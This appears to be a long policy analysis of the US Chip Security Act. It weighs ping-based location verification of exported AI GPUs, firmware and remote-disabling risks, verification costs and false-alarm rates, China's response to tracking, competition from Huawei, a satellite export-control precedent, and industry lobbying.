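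The table ranks four designs from the least added risk to the most, using the earlier example of a Malaysian data centre with 5,000 GPUs. The order is a judgement based on how each design works, because no public study has attacked all four and compared the results.

| Design | New targets for an attacker | Plausible worst result at the site | What the owner can do about a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
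| Site inspection | The inventory list and the inspector's access | Theft of the list, or tampering by a corrupt inspector | Escort the inspector and limit what leaves the building |
| Owner-run software | The agent on each server and the service that collects its reports | Exposure of fleet data, or control of servers through a malicious update | Update, isolate or remove it |
| Mandatory firmware | Code beneath the operating system and the keys that sign it | Lasting compromise of all 5,000 GPUs | Mostly wait for the maker's fix |
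| Remote disabling | The same code and keys, plus the command that stops a chip | Shutdown of all 5,000 GPUs, possibly with other sites | Very little until the maker restores them |

Inspection adds nothing to the chip, so a mistake at one site cannot spread to another through the hardware. Owner-run software can spread a mistake, but the owner can uninstall the software. Whether software is safer than firmware depends on how well each is built, and a small, well-tested firmware function could be safer than a large software agent with full control of the server.

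Remote disabling belongs at the bottom of the table however well its makers build it, because even the intended function can cause an outage. Under RAND's expiring licences, a chip would stop without an outside command if its licence were not renewed. A fault that prevented renewal would therefore shut down honest customers' GPUs without any attack.

Reber's strongest arguments apply to remote disabling, and O'Grady's warning about old chips also applies to firmware. Neither gives much reason to oppose inspections, or software that the owner can read and remove. The June text would let the Commerce Department accept inspections or such software, so the case for compulsory firmware would depend on how much harder it made cheating.

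## Does location verification work, and what would it cost?

The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the chip industry's trade body, has suggested that location checks might not work outside a laboratory. On 3 March 2026 its president, John Neuffer, said the association could not support "blanket mandates for new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms" such as those in the Chip Security Act. The statement (SIA, 2026) also called such features "complex, costly, and unproven". In a joint letter, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), the SIA and other trade associations asked a congressional committee to have industry experts and NIST evaluate the methods before Congress required any of them.

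Neuffer objects to mechanisms on the chip. The June 2026 text would also accept inspections and signed company statements, which need nothing on the chip, so his objection applies mainly to ping-based location verification. The text would also partly meet the associations' request, because Commerce would assess the methods before requiring any, although only after Congress passed the law.

### How a reply time limits distance

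A ping-based check has four steps:

1. A reference server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, which is a random number that nobody could have predicted, and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends the result back.
3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature, which shows which chip answered and that the answer belongs to this challenge.
4. The server works out how far away the chip could be, given the time that passed.

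The last step uses a simple formula:

greatest distance = signal speed × (round-trip time ÷ 2)

Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. If a GPU in Johor answers a server in Singapore in 2 milliseconds, the GPU is at most 200 km from the server, since the signal has to travel both ways. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, and the 5,200 km round trip would take at least 26 milliseconds, so the GPU cannot be in Shenzhen.

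Radio and laser signals travel through air at nearly 300 km per millisecond, faster than signals in fibre, so a cautious checker could use that speed instead. The 2-millisecond reply would then put the GPU within 300 km, and a reply from Shenzhen would take at least 17 milliseconds. *AI Compute Governance*, an online tutorial on the method, uses both speeds but multiplies them by the whole round-trip time instead of half, which doubles every distance. A check with that error would never place a distant chip nearby, but it would fail to rule out some places where the chip could not be.

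The owner of a chip can make it look farther away than it is, but not nearer. If the owner delayed a reply from a GPU in Johor to 30 milliseconds, the GPU would look as though it might be in China. The chip cannot reply early, because it has to receive a number before it can sign it. A computer in Singapore answering for a GPU in Shenzhen would have to get the signature from Shenzhen first, which would add to the measured response time. A quick signed reply is therefore strong evidence that the chip is close, but a slow one shows very little, because distance, a busy network or a deliberate delay could have caused it.

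The measured time also includes the time the chip takes to sign its reply. If signing took 30 milliseconds, the GPU in Johor would need 32 milliseconds to reply, and the server could establish only that it was within 3,200 km, a range that includes Shenzhen. Subtracting the usual signing time would help, but anyone who found a way to sign faster could then make a chip appear closer than it was. In a better design, the chip immediately returns a very short answer, computed from the challenge and some secret bits fixed in advance, and signs a record of the exchange afterwards. The server times only the short answer. Security researchers have studied such "distance-bounding" protocols for decades, originally to stop people from fooling door locks and payment cards from afar.

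### Several servers and real networks

A reply to one server only shows that the GPU is somewhere within a circle around that server. If a second server in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply from the same GPU in 4 milliseconds, the GPU must also be within 400 km of Kuala Lumpur, and so in the area where the two circles overlap. Adding more servers usually shrinks that area. El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026), drawing on the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, describes reference servers spread around the world and compares the idea to Apple's Find My function. That comparison overstates the precision of a ping, which can only narrow a GPU's position down to a region, whereas Find My can lead someone to lost headphones.

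In this example, the overlap still contains southern Malaysia, Singapore and some Indonesian islands. Only a narrow strait separates Johor from Singapore, so timing alone could not reliably show which of the two a chip is in. That matters little under the June text, where the only question is whether the chip has gone to a country such as China.

Precision matters most near China. Taipei is less than 200 km from the Chinese coast, so a chip that replies to a server in Taipei within 2 milliseconds could still be in China. Ruling that out would take a faster reply, or a second server on the far side of Taiwan to narrow the area.

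Network cables rarely run straight, and equipment along the way adds delay. *AI Compute Governance* reports reply times measured from the Fraser Valley in western Canada in September 2024. Amazon's cloud replied several times faster than Microsoft's, and the paper's doubled figure for the distance allowed by Microsoft's reply time reached across the Pacific. Both measurements came from the same place, so the gap reflected the networks and the servers' positions.

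A working system would therefore need reference servers with good connections close to the main data-centre regions. Academic tests on ordinary internet machines have achieved a median error of under 100 km, which is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, though half of the errors are larger than the median.

### What engineers have tested

The method is older than the debate about AI chips. *Server Location Verification and Server Location Pinning* (2016) describes a timing check that would let a web browser confirm where a website's server is. The researchers tested it in pilot experiments on PlanetLab, a worldwide network of research computers. They also suggested that cloud companies could use it to prove that customers' data stayed in a particular country, which is close to what a chip seller would have to show.

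In 2024, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), applied the idea to export controls. It found that timing was less precise than GPS but still precise enough for this purpose, and harder to fake.

Since then, someone has run the check on Nvidia's H100 chips. Transformer and *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026), a commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation, both mention the demonstration, but neither gives the number of chips, the distances or the size of the errors. The demonstration therefore shows that the method can run on an existing product when the owner cooperates, but not how often the check would fail across thousands of GPUs or how well it would withstand an owner trying to defeat it.

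Nvidia had also built similar location-verification software by the time the SIA, a trade association to which it belongs, called such mechanisms untested. In December 2025, less than three months before the SIA's statement, TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reported that Nvidia had privately demonstrated software that estimates a chip's position from communication delays with the company's own servers. That software became Fleet Intelligence.

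Many of those who say the method is ready favour the bill or have another interest in it. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a former Intel engineer who thinks a firmware update would be enough. GeoComply (2026), which argues that existing tools could do the job, sells location-checking technology. Other support comes from observers with less at stake. *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, in the trade magazine Semiconductor Engineering, calls the available methods relatively mature, and independent technical experts told Reuters that the technology was readily available (*US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*).

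The principle is therefore not "new", and calling location verification "infeasible" is hard to defend for recent Nvidia chips. "Untested" is a fair description of a compulsory system that covers several companies' products and operators who may want to cheat, because nobody has reported trying one.

### What Nvidia reportedly told Foster

Bill Foster, who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia privately agreed that chip tracking was feasible. He told MIT Technology Review on 12 November 2026 that when he discussed the technical questions with the company's representatives, they responded, "yeah, of course we can do this". According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Foster added that the representatives never put anything in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

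Foster wants the bill to pass, and there is no independent record of the conversation. It is also unclear what "this" covered. The representatives may have meant only that Nvidia could comply through inspections or company statements. Foster did not ask them why Nvidia was not adopting tracking voluntarily, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026).

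Foster's account is still plausible, because Nvidia had already demonstrated software that works in much the same way. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) Action Fund also quotes Nvidia as calling software verification "technically feasible to develop". MIT Technology Review judged that Foster's account went further than anything Nvidia had said publicly. The quote is consistent with that judgment, because a company can consider a product feasible to develop without saying that the product would let it meet a legal duty. Foster's account adds little to the technical evidence, but if it is accurate, Nvidia's engineers did not share the doubts that its trade association was expressing in public.

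### How the methods compare

The fullest public comparison of verification methods is *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of CSET. Feldgoise explained its results in the interview with Tavenner. The researchers reviewed five kinds of method: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation. Geolocation uses satellite signals, the chip's network connections or pings.

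They judged each method by whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. Every other method was too easy to defeat, and some were also too inaccurate or too hard to verify.

A case from October 2026 shows the weakness of relying on network connections to locate chips. Lava, an Israeli security company, found 32 of Nvidia's restricted B300 chips in the network of the state-owned operator China Telecom, according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. Lava detected them through Nvidia monitoring software, which data centres often leave reachable from outside, but could not tell where the chips physically were. A timed, signed reply from each chip might have settled whether they were in China.

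The June text would accept signed company statements, which are not among CSET's five categories. A statement is only as reliable as the inspections or records behind it. CSET recommends that BIS at first accept any method that meets all four criteria. By that standard, a cloud company's signed statement would not be enough unless physical inspections or pings supported it. The Chip Security Act lets Commerce be less strict.

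Feldgoise says pings also have "serious limitations". The check assumes that the signing key stays inside the chip. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel point out that someone with physical access might be able to extract the key and use a different machine to answer in the chip's place. They propose identifying each GPU by small physical differences between chips instead of by a stored key. Their method recognised the right GPU up to 100 per cent of the time, but only in small-scale tests. Someone could also try to corrupt a reference server, which is one reason to use several.

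Supporters of the bill accept that some people will defeat its location checks. In March 2026 its lead sponsors, Tom Cotton and Bill Huizenga, wrote to the commerce secretary that "no tool is foolproof" (Senator Cotton's office, 2026). The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that backs the bill, concedes that software and firmware checks are easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware. It argues that these checks would still deter smugglers who supply large data centres, who would have to fake the location of many thousands of chips.

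That argument is reasonable because China's AI developers need large clusters. Someone who diverts eight GPUs may be willing to spend weeks on each one, but doing the same for 8,000 would be very expensive. CSET also expects location checks to raise smugglers' costs, although Feldgoise says nobody can know how much smuggling this would deter.

### Chips that do not answer

A GPU smuggled to Shenzhen would probably never report its location, because its new owner would block the signal. The seller would know only that the chip had stopped responding to pings. Pings can therefore quickly confirm that a chip is where it should be, but they detect diversion mostly through missing responses, which have many innocent causes.

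A GPU does not respond to a ping if it is switched off, still in its box, in a repair depot or cut off from outside networks. This mattered in the Megaspeed case, where Nvidia found some of the missing boards in warehouses. A ping could not have distinguished those boards from smuggled ones, so someone had to go and look. CSET therefore recommends physical inspections as a supplement, especially for following up suspicious results.

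False alarms would be common if every missed reply counted. If one per cent of the 5,000 GPUs in the Malaysian data centre were down on a given day, 50 would miss the check even though they were still on site. Nvidia says tens of millions of its GPUs are in service in approved countries. If the rules covered ten million of them, the same rate would mean 100,000 missed replies a day, far more than BIS could examine. A longer grace period would prevent most of these false alarms, because operators repair or replace most faulty machines within weeks.

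How useful the remaining alarms are depends on how common diversion is. If *d* is the share of chips that someone has diverted, *f* is the share of honest chips that raise an alarm, and the check catches 90 per cent of diverted chips, then:

share of alarms that are real = 0.9*d* ÷ (0.9*d* + *f*(1 − *d*))

The table gives the results for some invented values.

| Share of chips diverted | Real alarms if 1% of honest chips raise one | Real alarms if 0.1% do |
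|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8% | 47% |
| 0.5% | 31% | 82% |
| 1% | 48% | 90% |

Nvidia told Tom's Hardware that recent court cases had found diversion of "less than one half of one percent". If the true rate for all chips is close to half a per cent, and one per cent of chips that have not been diverted raise an alarm, about two thirds of alarms would be false. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1 per cent would make more than four fifths of them real. The length of the grace period, which the bill leaves to Commerce, could therefore determine whether BIS receives mostly useful leads or mostly records of repairs.

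Investigators could also look for patterns across chips. Ordinary faults affect scattered chips, while a power cut affects a whole building and usually ends within hours. If 500 of the 5,000 GPUs stop responding in the same week and don't start again, while the rest keep responding, neither explanation fits well. Smuggling is more likely to produce this pattern because smugglers often move chips by the server or pallet.

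Hoefer warns about false alarms and the burden on honest companies. He also says that tracking chips in real time is "simply not feasible at scale" because it would take vast infrastructure and close international cooperation. But the bill does not require real-time tracking, and an occasional ping from a few nearby servers would need much less of both. His objection that a chip's location does not reveal who is using it is harder to answer.

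### What the checks might cost

CSET simulated more than ten million scenarios to estimate what pings and physical inspections would cost and how many diverted chips each would find. In every scenario, pings found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as inspections did. CSET concludes in a summary that the most effective approach would probably combine a ping system with a small number of inspections.

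A result that holds in every scenario does not depend on a single guess about prices or smuggling rates, but it still depends on any assumption that all the scenarios share. For example, pings would look much worse if smugglers found a cheap way to fake the replies.

IAPS's 2024 paper estimates that a timing-based system for AI chips would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. That seems too small to cover each chip maker's own engineering or the staff who follow up on missed replies. The figure is more useful as an estimate for the shared part of the system, mainly the reference servers, and suggests these would be cheap.

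The following calculation shows which costs might matter most. It assumes 500 foreign data centres with 5,000 GPUs each, or 2.5 million GPUs in all. Every price except the one for the reference servers is invented.

| Item | Assumption | Cost per year | Per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspecting every site | Two visits at $20,000 each | $20 million | $8.00 |
| Reference servers | $1 million over four years | $0.25 million | $0.10 |
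| Software and support | Fixed budget | $10 million | $4.00 |
| Following up silent chips | 30,000 cases at $200 each | $6 million | $2.40 |
| Inspecting one site in 20 | One visit at $20,000 | $0.5 million | $0.20 |

The last four rows make up the combination that CSET recommends, which would cost $16.75 million a year, or $6.70 per GPU. The reference servers are the cheapest part. Most of the money would go to engineering and to staff who investigate why chips have stopped responding. If one compliant chip in 100 needed follow-up each month, instead of the one in 1,000 assumed here, the follow-up alone would cost $60 million a year, and the combination would cost far more than inspecting every site twice a year.

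At these prices, inspecting every site could also be cheaper than software for a small fleet, because software costs about the same for 50 data centres as for 500. CSET instead measures the number of diverted chips found per dollar, and a daily check has many more chances to find them than two visits a year.

Signed statements would probably cost the least. A cloud company that already keeps a good inventory would mainly have to pay someone to review it and sign. An owner could lie just as cheaply, although anyone within reach of American law would risk prosecution for making a false statement to the US government.

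None of these sums would make a chip much more expensive. Eight dollars is about 0.05% of the $17,000 per H100-equivalent allegedly paid for the Supermicro servers. The SIA's description, "costly", could still be right for a small chip designer, because the same $10 million software budget spread over 50,000 exported GPUs would come to $200 each. It could also be right if Commerce required new hardware, though the June text does not direct it to.

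### Who should pay

The Chip Security Act offers companies no money, and the Congressional Budget Office's estimate of $12 million covers only BIS's own work. Sellers would have to build or buy the verification systems and would probably pass some of the cost on to customers. Customers would also spend staff time answering queries and receiving inspectors.

In 1994, Congress passed the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA). Telephone networks were becoming digital, and the police feared they would no longer be able to tap calls even with a court order. The law required carriers to keep their networks open to lawful wiretaps, and Congress authorised $500 million (roughly $1.1 billion in today's money) to help cover their costs.

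Under CALEA, the government was to pay the reasonable costs of modifying equipment that carriers had installed by the start of 1995. Carriers generally had to pay for changes to newer equipment, unless the Federal Communications Commission found that compliance was not "reasonably achievable".

CALEA's money was meant to pay for changing installed equipment. Most of that cost would not arise under the Chip Security Act, which covers chips already abroad only if someone moves or resells them.

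A chip seller also differs from a telephone carrier in that it profits from the export that creates the risk, chooses its distributors and can refuse a suspicious buyer. A carrier earned nothing from a wiretap and had little influence over which customers the police wanted to wiretap. It is fair to expect a company with Nvidia's margins to pay for its own software. The case for public funding is stronger for small designers, whose cost per chip would be higher even though their chips account for little of the smuggling.

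CALEA also shows how long such requirements can take to implement. Congress left the technical design largely to industry, which did not publish a standard until December 1997, and regulators moved the main compliance deadline from October 1998 to June 2000. Carriers, privacy groups and the FBI spent much of that time disputing how much the police should be able to collect. The Chip Security Act would give companies one year. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* lists several methods as achievable in about that time. But CALEA's delays came largely from disputes over the requirements, and the Chip Security Act leaves many of its own requirements open.

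Who pays could also affect which method companies choose. If sellers bear the whole cost and Commerce accepts any of the four methods, many will prefer signed statements, which are cheap but give the weakest evidence. Commerce could counter this by accepting statements only when inspections or pings support them. Congress could also pay for reference servers that every chip maker may use, so that small companies would have to build only their own software. By IAPS's estimate, the servers would cost less than BIS's own budget for the Act.

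## Would foreign customers buy from other suppliers?

The chip makers' broadest objection is that foreign customers may not want chips that report to the American government, and may buy from other suppliers. According to Transformer, Nvidia treats fears of backdoors and chip tracking as one problem, because both weaken foreign customers' trust and could reduce its market share.

The argument is strongest over the long term. A data-centre operator in Riyadh or Jakarta keeps its chips for years, and American law may change in that time. The operator might accept an occasional ping but worry that a later Congress will require a licence check that can stop the chips, as Foster has proposed. If even a few such buyers went to Huawei, China's leading AI chip maker, they would pay for its research and give programmers a reason to write software for its chips. Huawei's next generation would then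 attract more buyers. The United States would lose influence as well as revenue, since it has much less power to set conditions on chips that its companies don't sell.

Trump administration officials have similarly argued that selling China less advanced American chips would deny Huawei revenue and know-how, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Advisor Perspectives (2025).

A customer could not avoid the Chip Security Act's requirements by switching from Nvidia to AMD, because the Act would cover AMD's chips too. The objection therefore depends on customers switching to suppliers outside the United States, in practice mostly Huawei.

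### How China responded

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20. Weeks earlier, the US government had agreed to let Nvidia resume selling the chip to China. In a statement translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), the regulator said that American lawmakers wanted exported chips to have tracking features. Export Compliance Daily's *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible Security Risks of Exported H20 Chips* (2025) takes this as a reference to the Chip Security Act. The regulator also said that American experts had called Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technology mature. Supporters of the bill had made a similar point about tracking to show that the bill was practical. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors.

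A summons can come before a formal security review, though it is not itself a penalty under Chinese law. In 2023 the same regulator reviewed Micron, an American memory chip maker, and failed it within two months. Some operators of critical infrastructure then had to remove Micron's products, and other Chinese companies became wary of buying them.

In the weeks around the summons, Chinese authorities sent companies notices discouraging them from using the H20, especially for government or national-security work. The notices did not ban the chip. In some of them, the authorities asked companies why they had chosen the H20 over a Chinese product and whether they had found any security problems.

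In September the regulator told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip designed for China, and to cancel their orders. The Financial Times initially reported that the order covered "all" Nvidia AI chips, then removed the word, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Tells Tech Cos to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chips* (2025).

That October, the Financial Times' *China launches customs crackdown on Nvidia AI chips* reported that customs officers had begun strict checks at major ports to enforce the guidance. Chinese customs had previously done little to stop chip imports if the importer paid the duty. One person told the newspaper that the checks had grown to cover all advanced chips, partly to catch smuggled ones. If so, Chinese customs officers were looking for some of the same smuggled chips as American export officials.

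The H200 had a similar reception in 2026. Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, and in August Beijing began admitting limited numbers case by case. Each company was reportedly allowed up to 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside the mainland, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. By November about 600,000 H200s were being held in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, which cites Reuters for that figure, says Nvidia did not explain why it had stopped shipping the chips.

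### Was tracking the cause?

China was discouraging purchases of Nvidia chips before Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. Bloomberg reported in September 2024 that officials were urging companies to choose Chinese processors over Nvidia's H20. China also adopted energy-efficiency standards that the H20 did not meet and told data centres to buy at least half of their AI chips from Chinese makers.

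A remark by Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, may also have hardened China's position. On 15 July 2025 he said on television that the aim of selling the H20 was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. Some senior Chinese leaders found this insulting, and regulators looked for ways to move companies off the chip, according to Tom's Hardware's *China Tells Tech Giants to Halt Nvidia H20 Orders*.

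Beijing's later decisions fit its industrial policy better than a fear of tracking. The Financial Times reported that officials acted in autumn 2025 because they had concluded that Chinese chips could match the ones Nvidia made for China. Tracking became more likely after Nvidia demonstrated its location software in December 2025 and a House committee approved the bill in March 2026, yet in August Beijing let in some H200s. A government mainly afraid of tracking would have been more likely to refuse them all. Lennart Heim, then a researcher at RAND, said in 2025 that Beijing seemed to be using regulatory uncertainty to reserve enough of the market to absorb Huawei's output, while letting companies buy American chips to meet the rest of their needs.

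The security concern may still have been sincere. People familiar with the discussions told Bloomberg that Chinese officials worried Nvidia's chips might allow location tracking and remote shutdown, and that they also cared about the growth of the domestic chip industry. The guidance was strictest for government work, where leaked locations could do the most harm. China has also kept Tesla cars and iPhones out of some sensitive places. The American proposal probably made Nvidia's chips harder to sell for sensitive uses, and it gave the regulator a public reason to act. But China would probably have turned away most of the other sales even without the proposal.

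The sales still at risk in China are shrinking anyway. Morgan Stanley expects Chinese companies to supply 86 per cent of a $67 billion domestic AI chip market by 2030, up from less than half in 2025, according to *Το σχέδιο της Huawei να γίνει η «Nvidia της Κίνας»* on the Greek site Reporter.gr. That would leave about $9 billion a year for all foreign suppliers, far below the $50 billion Huang has said the Chinese market is worth.

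China's experience supports one part of the objection. The Standard's *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet* attributes Huawei's large role in the Chinese market directly to American export controls, which cut customers off from Nvidia. A location check would cut customers off only if they refused to accept it.

### What Huawei can offer

Huawei could not supply many foreign buyers in 2026 even if they wanted its chips. Eric Xu, one of its rotating chairmen, said in September that the company could not meet demand in China and so had no plan for a full-scale expansion abroad. He said it was selling limited volumes to some countries, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. The main obstacle is that SMIC, the Chinese foundry that makes the chips, has been slow to expand its most advanced production lines. The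 Chinese AI developer DeepSeek alone plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*.

Huawei's chips are also slower than Nvidia's. The table compares how fast they calculate with 8-bit numbers, in petaflops (thousands of trillions of operations a second), and how fast they read their memory. Memory speed often limits how quickly a model answers questions, while calculation speed matters more in training.

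| Chip | Release date | 8-bit speed (petaflops) | Memory speed (terabytes a second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | Late 2023 | About 2 | 4.8 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | Late 2026 | 1 | 4.0 |
| Nvidia R200 | Late 2026 | 17.5 | 19.2 |
| Huawei Ascend 960DT | Early 2027 (planned) | 2 | 9.6 |
| Huawei Ascend 980 | 2029 (planned) | 7.2 | 38.4 |

The figures come from Tom's Hardware, except the H200's calculation speed, which it lists as 4 petaflops, apparently by counting a shortcut that skips zeros in the data. Without the shortcut, the H200 is about as fast as the H100. The Ascend 960DT should therefore match the calculation speed of a chip Nvidia released more than three years earlier, and read its memory twice as fast. Even the Ascend 980, planned for 2029, would have less than half the R200's calculation speed.

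Huawei makes up for slower chips by connecting more of them. One planned system joins 15,488 Ascend 960s, and Huawei's networking technology will soon allow clusters of up to 100,000 chips, according to The Straits Times. But these systems would use much more electricity than Nvidia hardware for the same work. A Malaysian data centre that replaced 5,000 H100s with Ascend 950DTs would need nearly 10,000 of them to match the H100s' 8-bit speed, and more if the larger system lost some efficiency in moving data.

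The data centre's customers would have to change their software too. Most AI companies have built their programs on CUDA, Nvidia's programming system. Moving to Huawei's equivalent, CANN, means rewriting some code and retuning it for different hardware. Tom's Hardware calls Nvidia's software the main reason Chinese companies hesitate to switch.

Biden administration officials once estimated that losing the H20 would make running advanced AI models three to six times more expensive for Chinese companies. The estimate is a rough guide to the cost of switching suppliers, which is probably lower now that Huawei has newer chips.

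Foreign buyers would also face a legal risk. In May 2025 BIS warned that using certain Huawei Ascend chips could violate American export controls, because Huawei had probably designed or made them with restricted American technology.

These obstacles may shrink. Huawei has published a schedule of yearly chip releases up to 2029, and Boursorama's *Huawei affirme que la demande en puces d'IA dépasse l'offre* reports that Xu expects many Chinese developers to start training on the Ascend 950DT in 2027. A final rule under the Chip Security Act might not come until the end of that year. The market-share warning is therefore weaker for 2027 than for 2029, when Huawei may have chips to spare and customers may know more about how the American rules work.

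### Buyers in the Gulf, South-East Asia and Europe

The largest Gulf buyers have accepted conditions much more demanding than a location check. G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company with close ties to the government, agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its operations before Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in 2024. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Both had to meet strict security and reporting requirements.

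Both companies wanted the chips enough to accept these terms, but they are not typical customers. Their governments want close relations with Washington, the approvals were part of wider diplomatic agreements, and the companies could negotiate terms before they bought. A private buyer might worry more about a rule that the Commerce Department could later tighten.

In South-East Asia, the buyers most likely to switch suppliers are neoclouds with Chinese tenants, and they would do so mainly because of the November 2026 rule on whom they may serve. Rudometkin's willingness to install Nvidia's software suggests that tracking alone bothers companies there less. Local cloud companies also have to enrol in Fleet Intelligence to become official Nvidia partners, which gives them preferred access to chips, according to Tom's Hardware.

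Huawei has shown interest in Malaysia and Egypt, according to The Straits Times. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced that the country would deploy 3,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips, but her office withdrew the statement almost at once. The episode shows some interest in an alternative supplier, but also how sensitive buying from Huawei can be for a government that wants American chips.

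There is little evidence that European customers would switch suppliers. European governments and companies have worried for years about depending on American cloud providers, partly because the CLOUD Act, a 2018 law, lets American authorities demand data that those providers hold abroad. Location checks could add to that worry. But no European company makes a comparable AI chip in large numbers, and several European governments have restricted Huawei in their mobile networks. A wary European buyer is more likely to ask for inspections or signed statements, which the June 2026 text allows, than to switch to Huawei.

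Even if some buyers left, Nvidia might not lose revenue while its chips are scarce. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year, or 10 to 14 per cent at the current rate. Colette Kress replied that the rule would not affect total revenue because so many other customers were waiting, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Location checks would forbid far fewer sales than that rule, so by Kress's reasoning they should cost Nvidia even less. Her answer depends on the shortage lasting, and it does not address the influence Nvidia would lose if it sold a chip to Texas instead of Jakarta for the same money and the Indonesian buyer had to look for another supplier.

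### The satellite precedent

People who fear that export rules will drive customers away often point to commercial satellites. In the 1990s two American satellite makers, Loral and Hughes, helped Chinese engineers investigate failed rocket launches, and congressional investigators concluded that the advice could improve China's missiles. Congress responded in the defence bill for 1999 by putting communications satellites on the US Munitions List from March of that year. Companies then had to get export licences from the State Department under its arms-trade rules, known as ITAR. The Commerce Department had previously licensed most of these satellites under looser rules.

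The new rules also affected foreign manufacturers. Sending a European satellite with a single ITAR-controlled American part to another country required American permission, which Washington would not give for launches in China. The French company Alcatel, whose space business later became part of Thales Alenia Space, therefore sold satellites advertised as "ITAR-free", and China launched several on its own rockets. The label turned out to be doubtful. In 2013 an American supplier, Aeroflex, settled charges that it had exported controlled parts without the right licences, and Thales Alenia stopped offering the line. By then Congress had let the president loosen the rules, and most commercial satellites returned to Commerce's control in 2014, but the ban on exports to China stayed.

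American companies' share of the market fell during this period. It went from 73 per cent of commercial satellite exports in 1995 to 25 per cent in 2005, according to an industry statistic that critics of the rules often quoted. But that comparison starts four years before the rules changed, and buyers ordered only about 20 large communications satellites in a typical year, so a few contracts could change the share a lot. Demand also slumped after the telecommunications crash of 2000, while European manufacturers were merging and improving.

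In a Commerce Department survey published in 2014, American space companies estimated that export controls had cost them roughly $1 billion to $2 billion in sales between 2009 and 2012. The companies had an interest in reporting a high figure. The ITAR-free satellites are still good evidence that some customers changed suppliers because of the rules, though nobody has established how many.

The satellite controls resemble slow licensing more than tracking. Buyers objected to waiting for American approval and to Washington's power over where they could launch. The location requirement in the Chip Security Act would not by itself require a new licence. Satellite buyers also had good European alternatives in 1999, while the main alternative for buyers of AI chips in 2026 is a slower Huawei chip that is in short supply. The precedent is more worrying for the long term, because Congress took about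 14 years to allow the change to be reversed, and by then foreign manufacturers had designed products to avoid the American rules.

### Could location checks lead to more exports?

Supporters of the bill think location checks would help American companies sell more. The Foundation for American Innovation argues that the United States could spread its AI technology widely if it were confident that chips were reaching the intended buyers. For example, a licensing officer may delay or refuse an order for Malaysia because nobody can say where the chips will be in a year. If the seller could check the chips' location, the officer might approve the order sooner or allow a larger one.

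The Gulf approvals offer some support, because Washington allowed large sales to buyers that accepted security and reporting conditions. But the two governments' diplomatic importance and promises to invest in the United States could explain the approvals equally well. The announcements also don't show that location checks were among the conditions or shortened the wait for approval.

The November 2026 rule contains a similar exchange. Under its exemption for American-owned recipients in Malaysia and four other countries, BIS accepts monthly reports in place of a licence. But a Malaysian-owned data centre that reported just as much would still need a licence.

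Better evidence would come from comparing how long BIS takes to decide licence applications for similar orders with and without location checks, and how often it approves each. BIS could run this comparison by promising some buyers a decision within a fixed time if they accepted the checks. The June text provides only for a later report on whether to loosen controls, and would not entitle customers who accept location checks to a faster licence.

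## How have companies influenced the rules in Washington?

Rules on chip exports can cost a few companies a great deal, while everyone in the United States shares any security the rules bring. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that the smaller group usually organises better in such cases. Most people leave the campaigning to others because they enjoy a public benefit whether or not they campaigned for it. A company with billions of dollars at stake will campaign even if it has to pay the whole cost.

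Huang has estimated the Chinese market at $50 billion a year. If Nvidia won half of it, the company would keep nearly $19 billion a year after direct costs. A $5 million lobbying campaign would pay for itself if it raised the chance of winning those sales for a single year by one in 3,700. By contrast, if tighter controls were worth a hypothetical $1 billion a year to the American public, the benefit would be about $3 a person, which would give almost no one a reason to read a bill.

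Olson also expected the largest member of a small group to do most of the work while the others benefit without contributing. AMD, for instance, can use any loosening of the rules that Nvidia wins. But his theory is better at predicting who will lobby than who will succeed. Chip makers sometimes face opponents with large stakes of their own, as Nvidia did when Microsoft and Amazon backed the GAIN AI Act. A politician can also take up a cause before the public has organised behind it.

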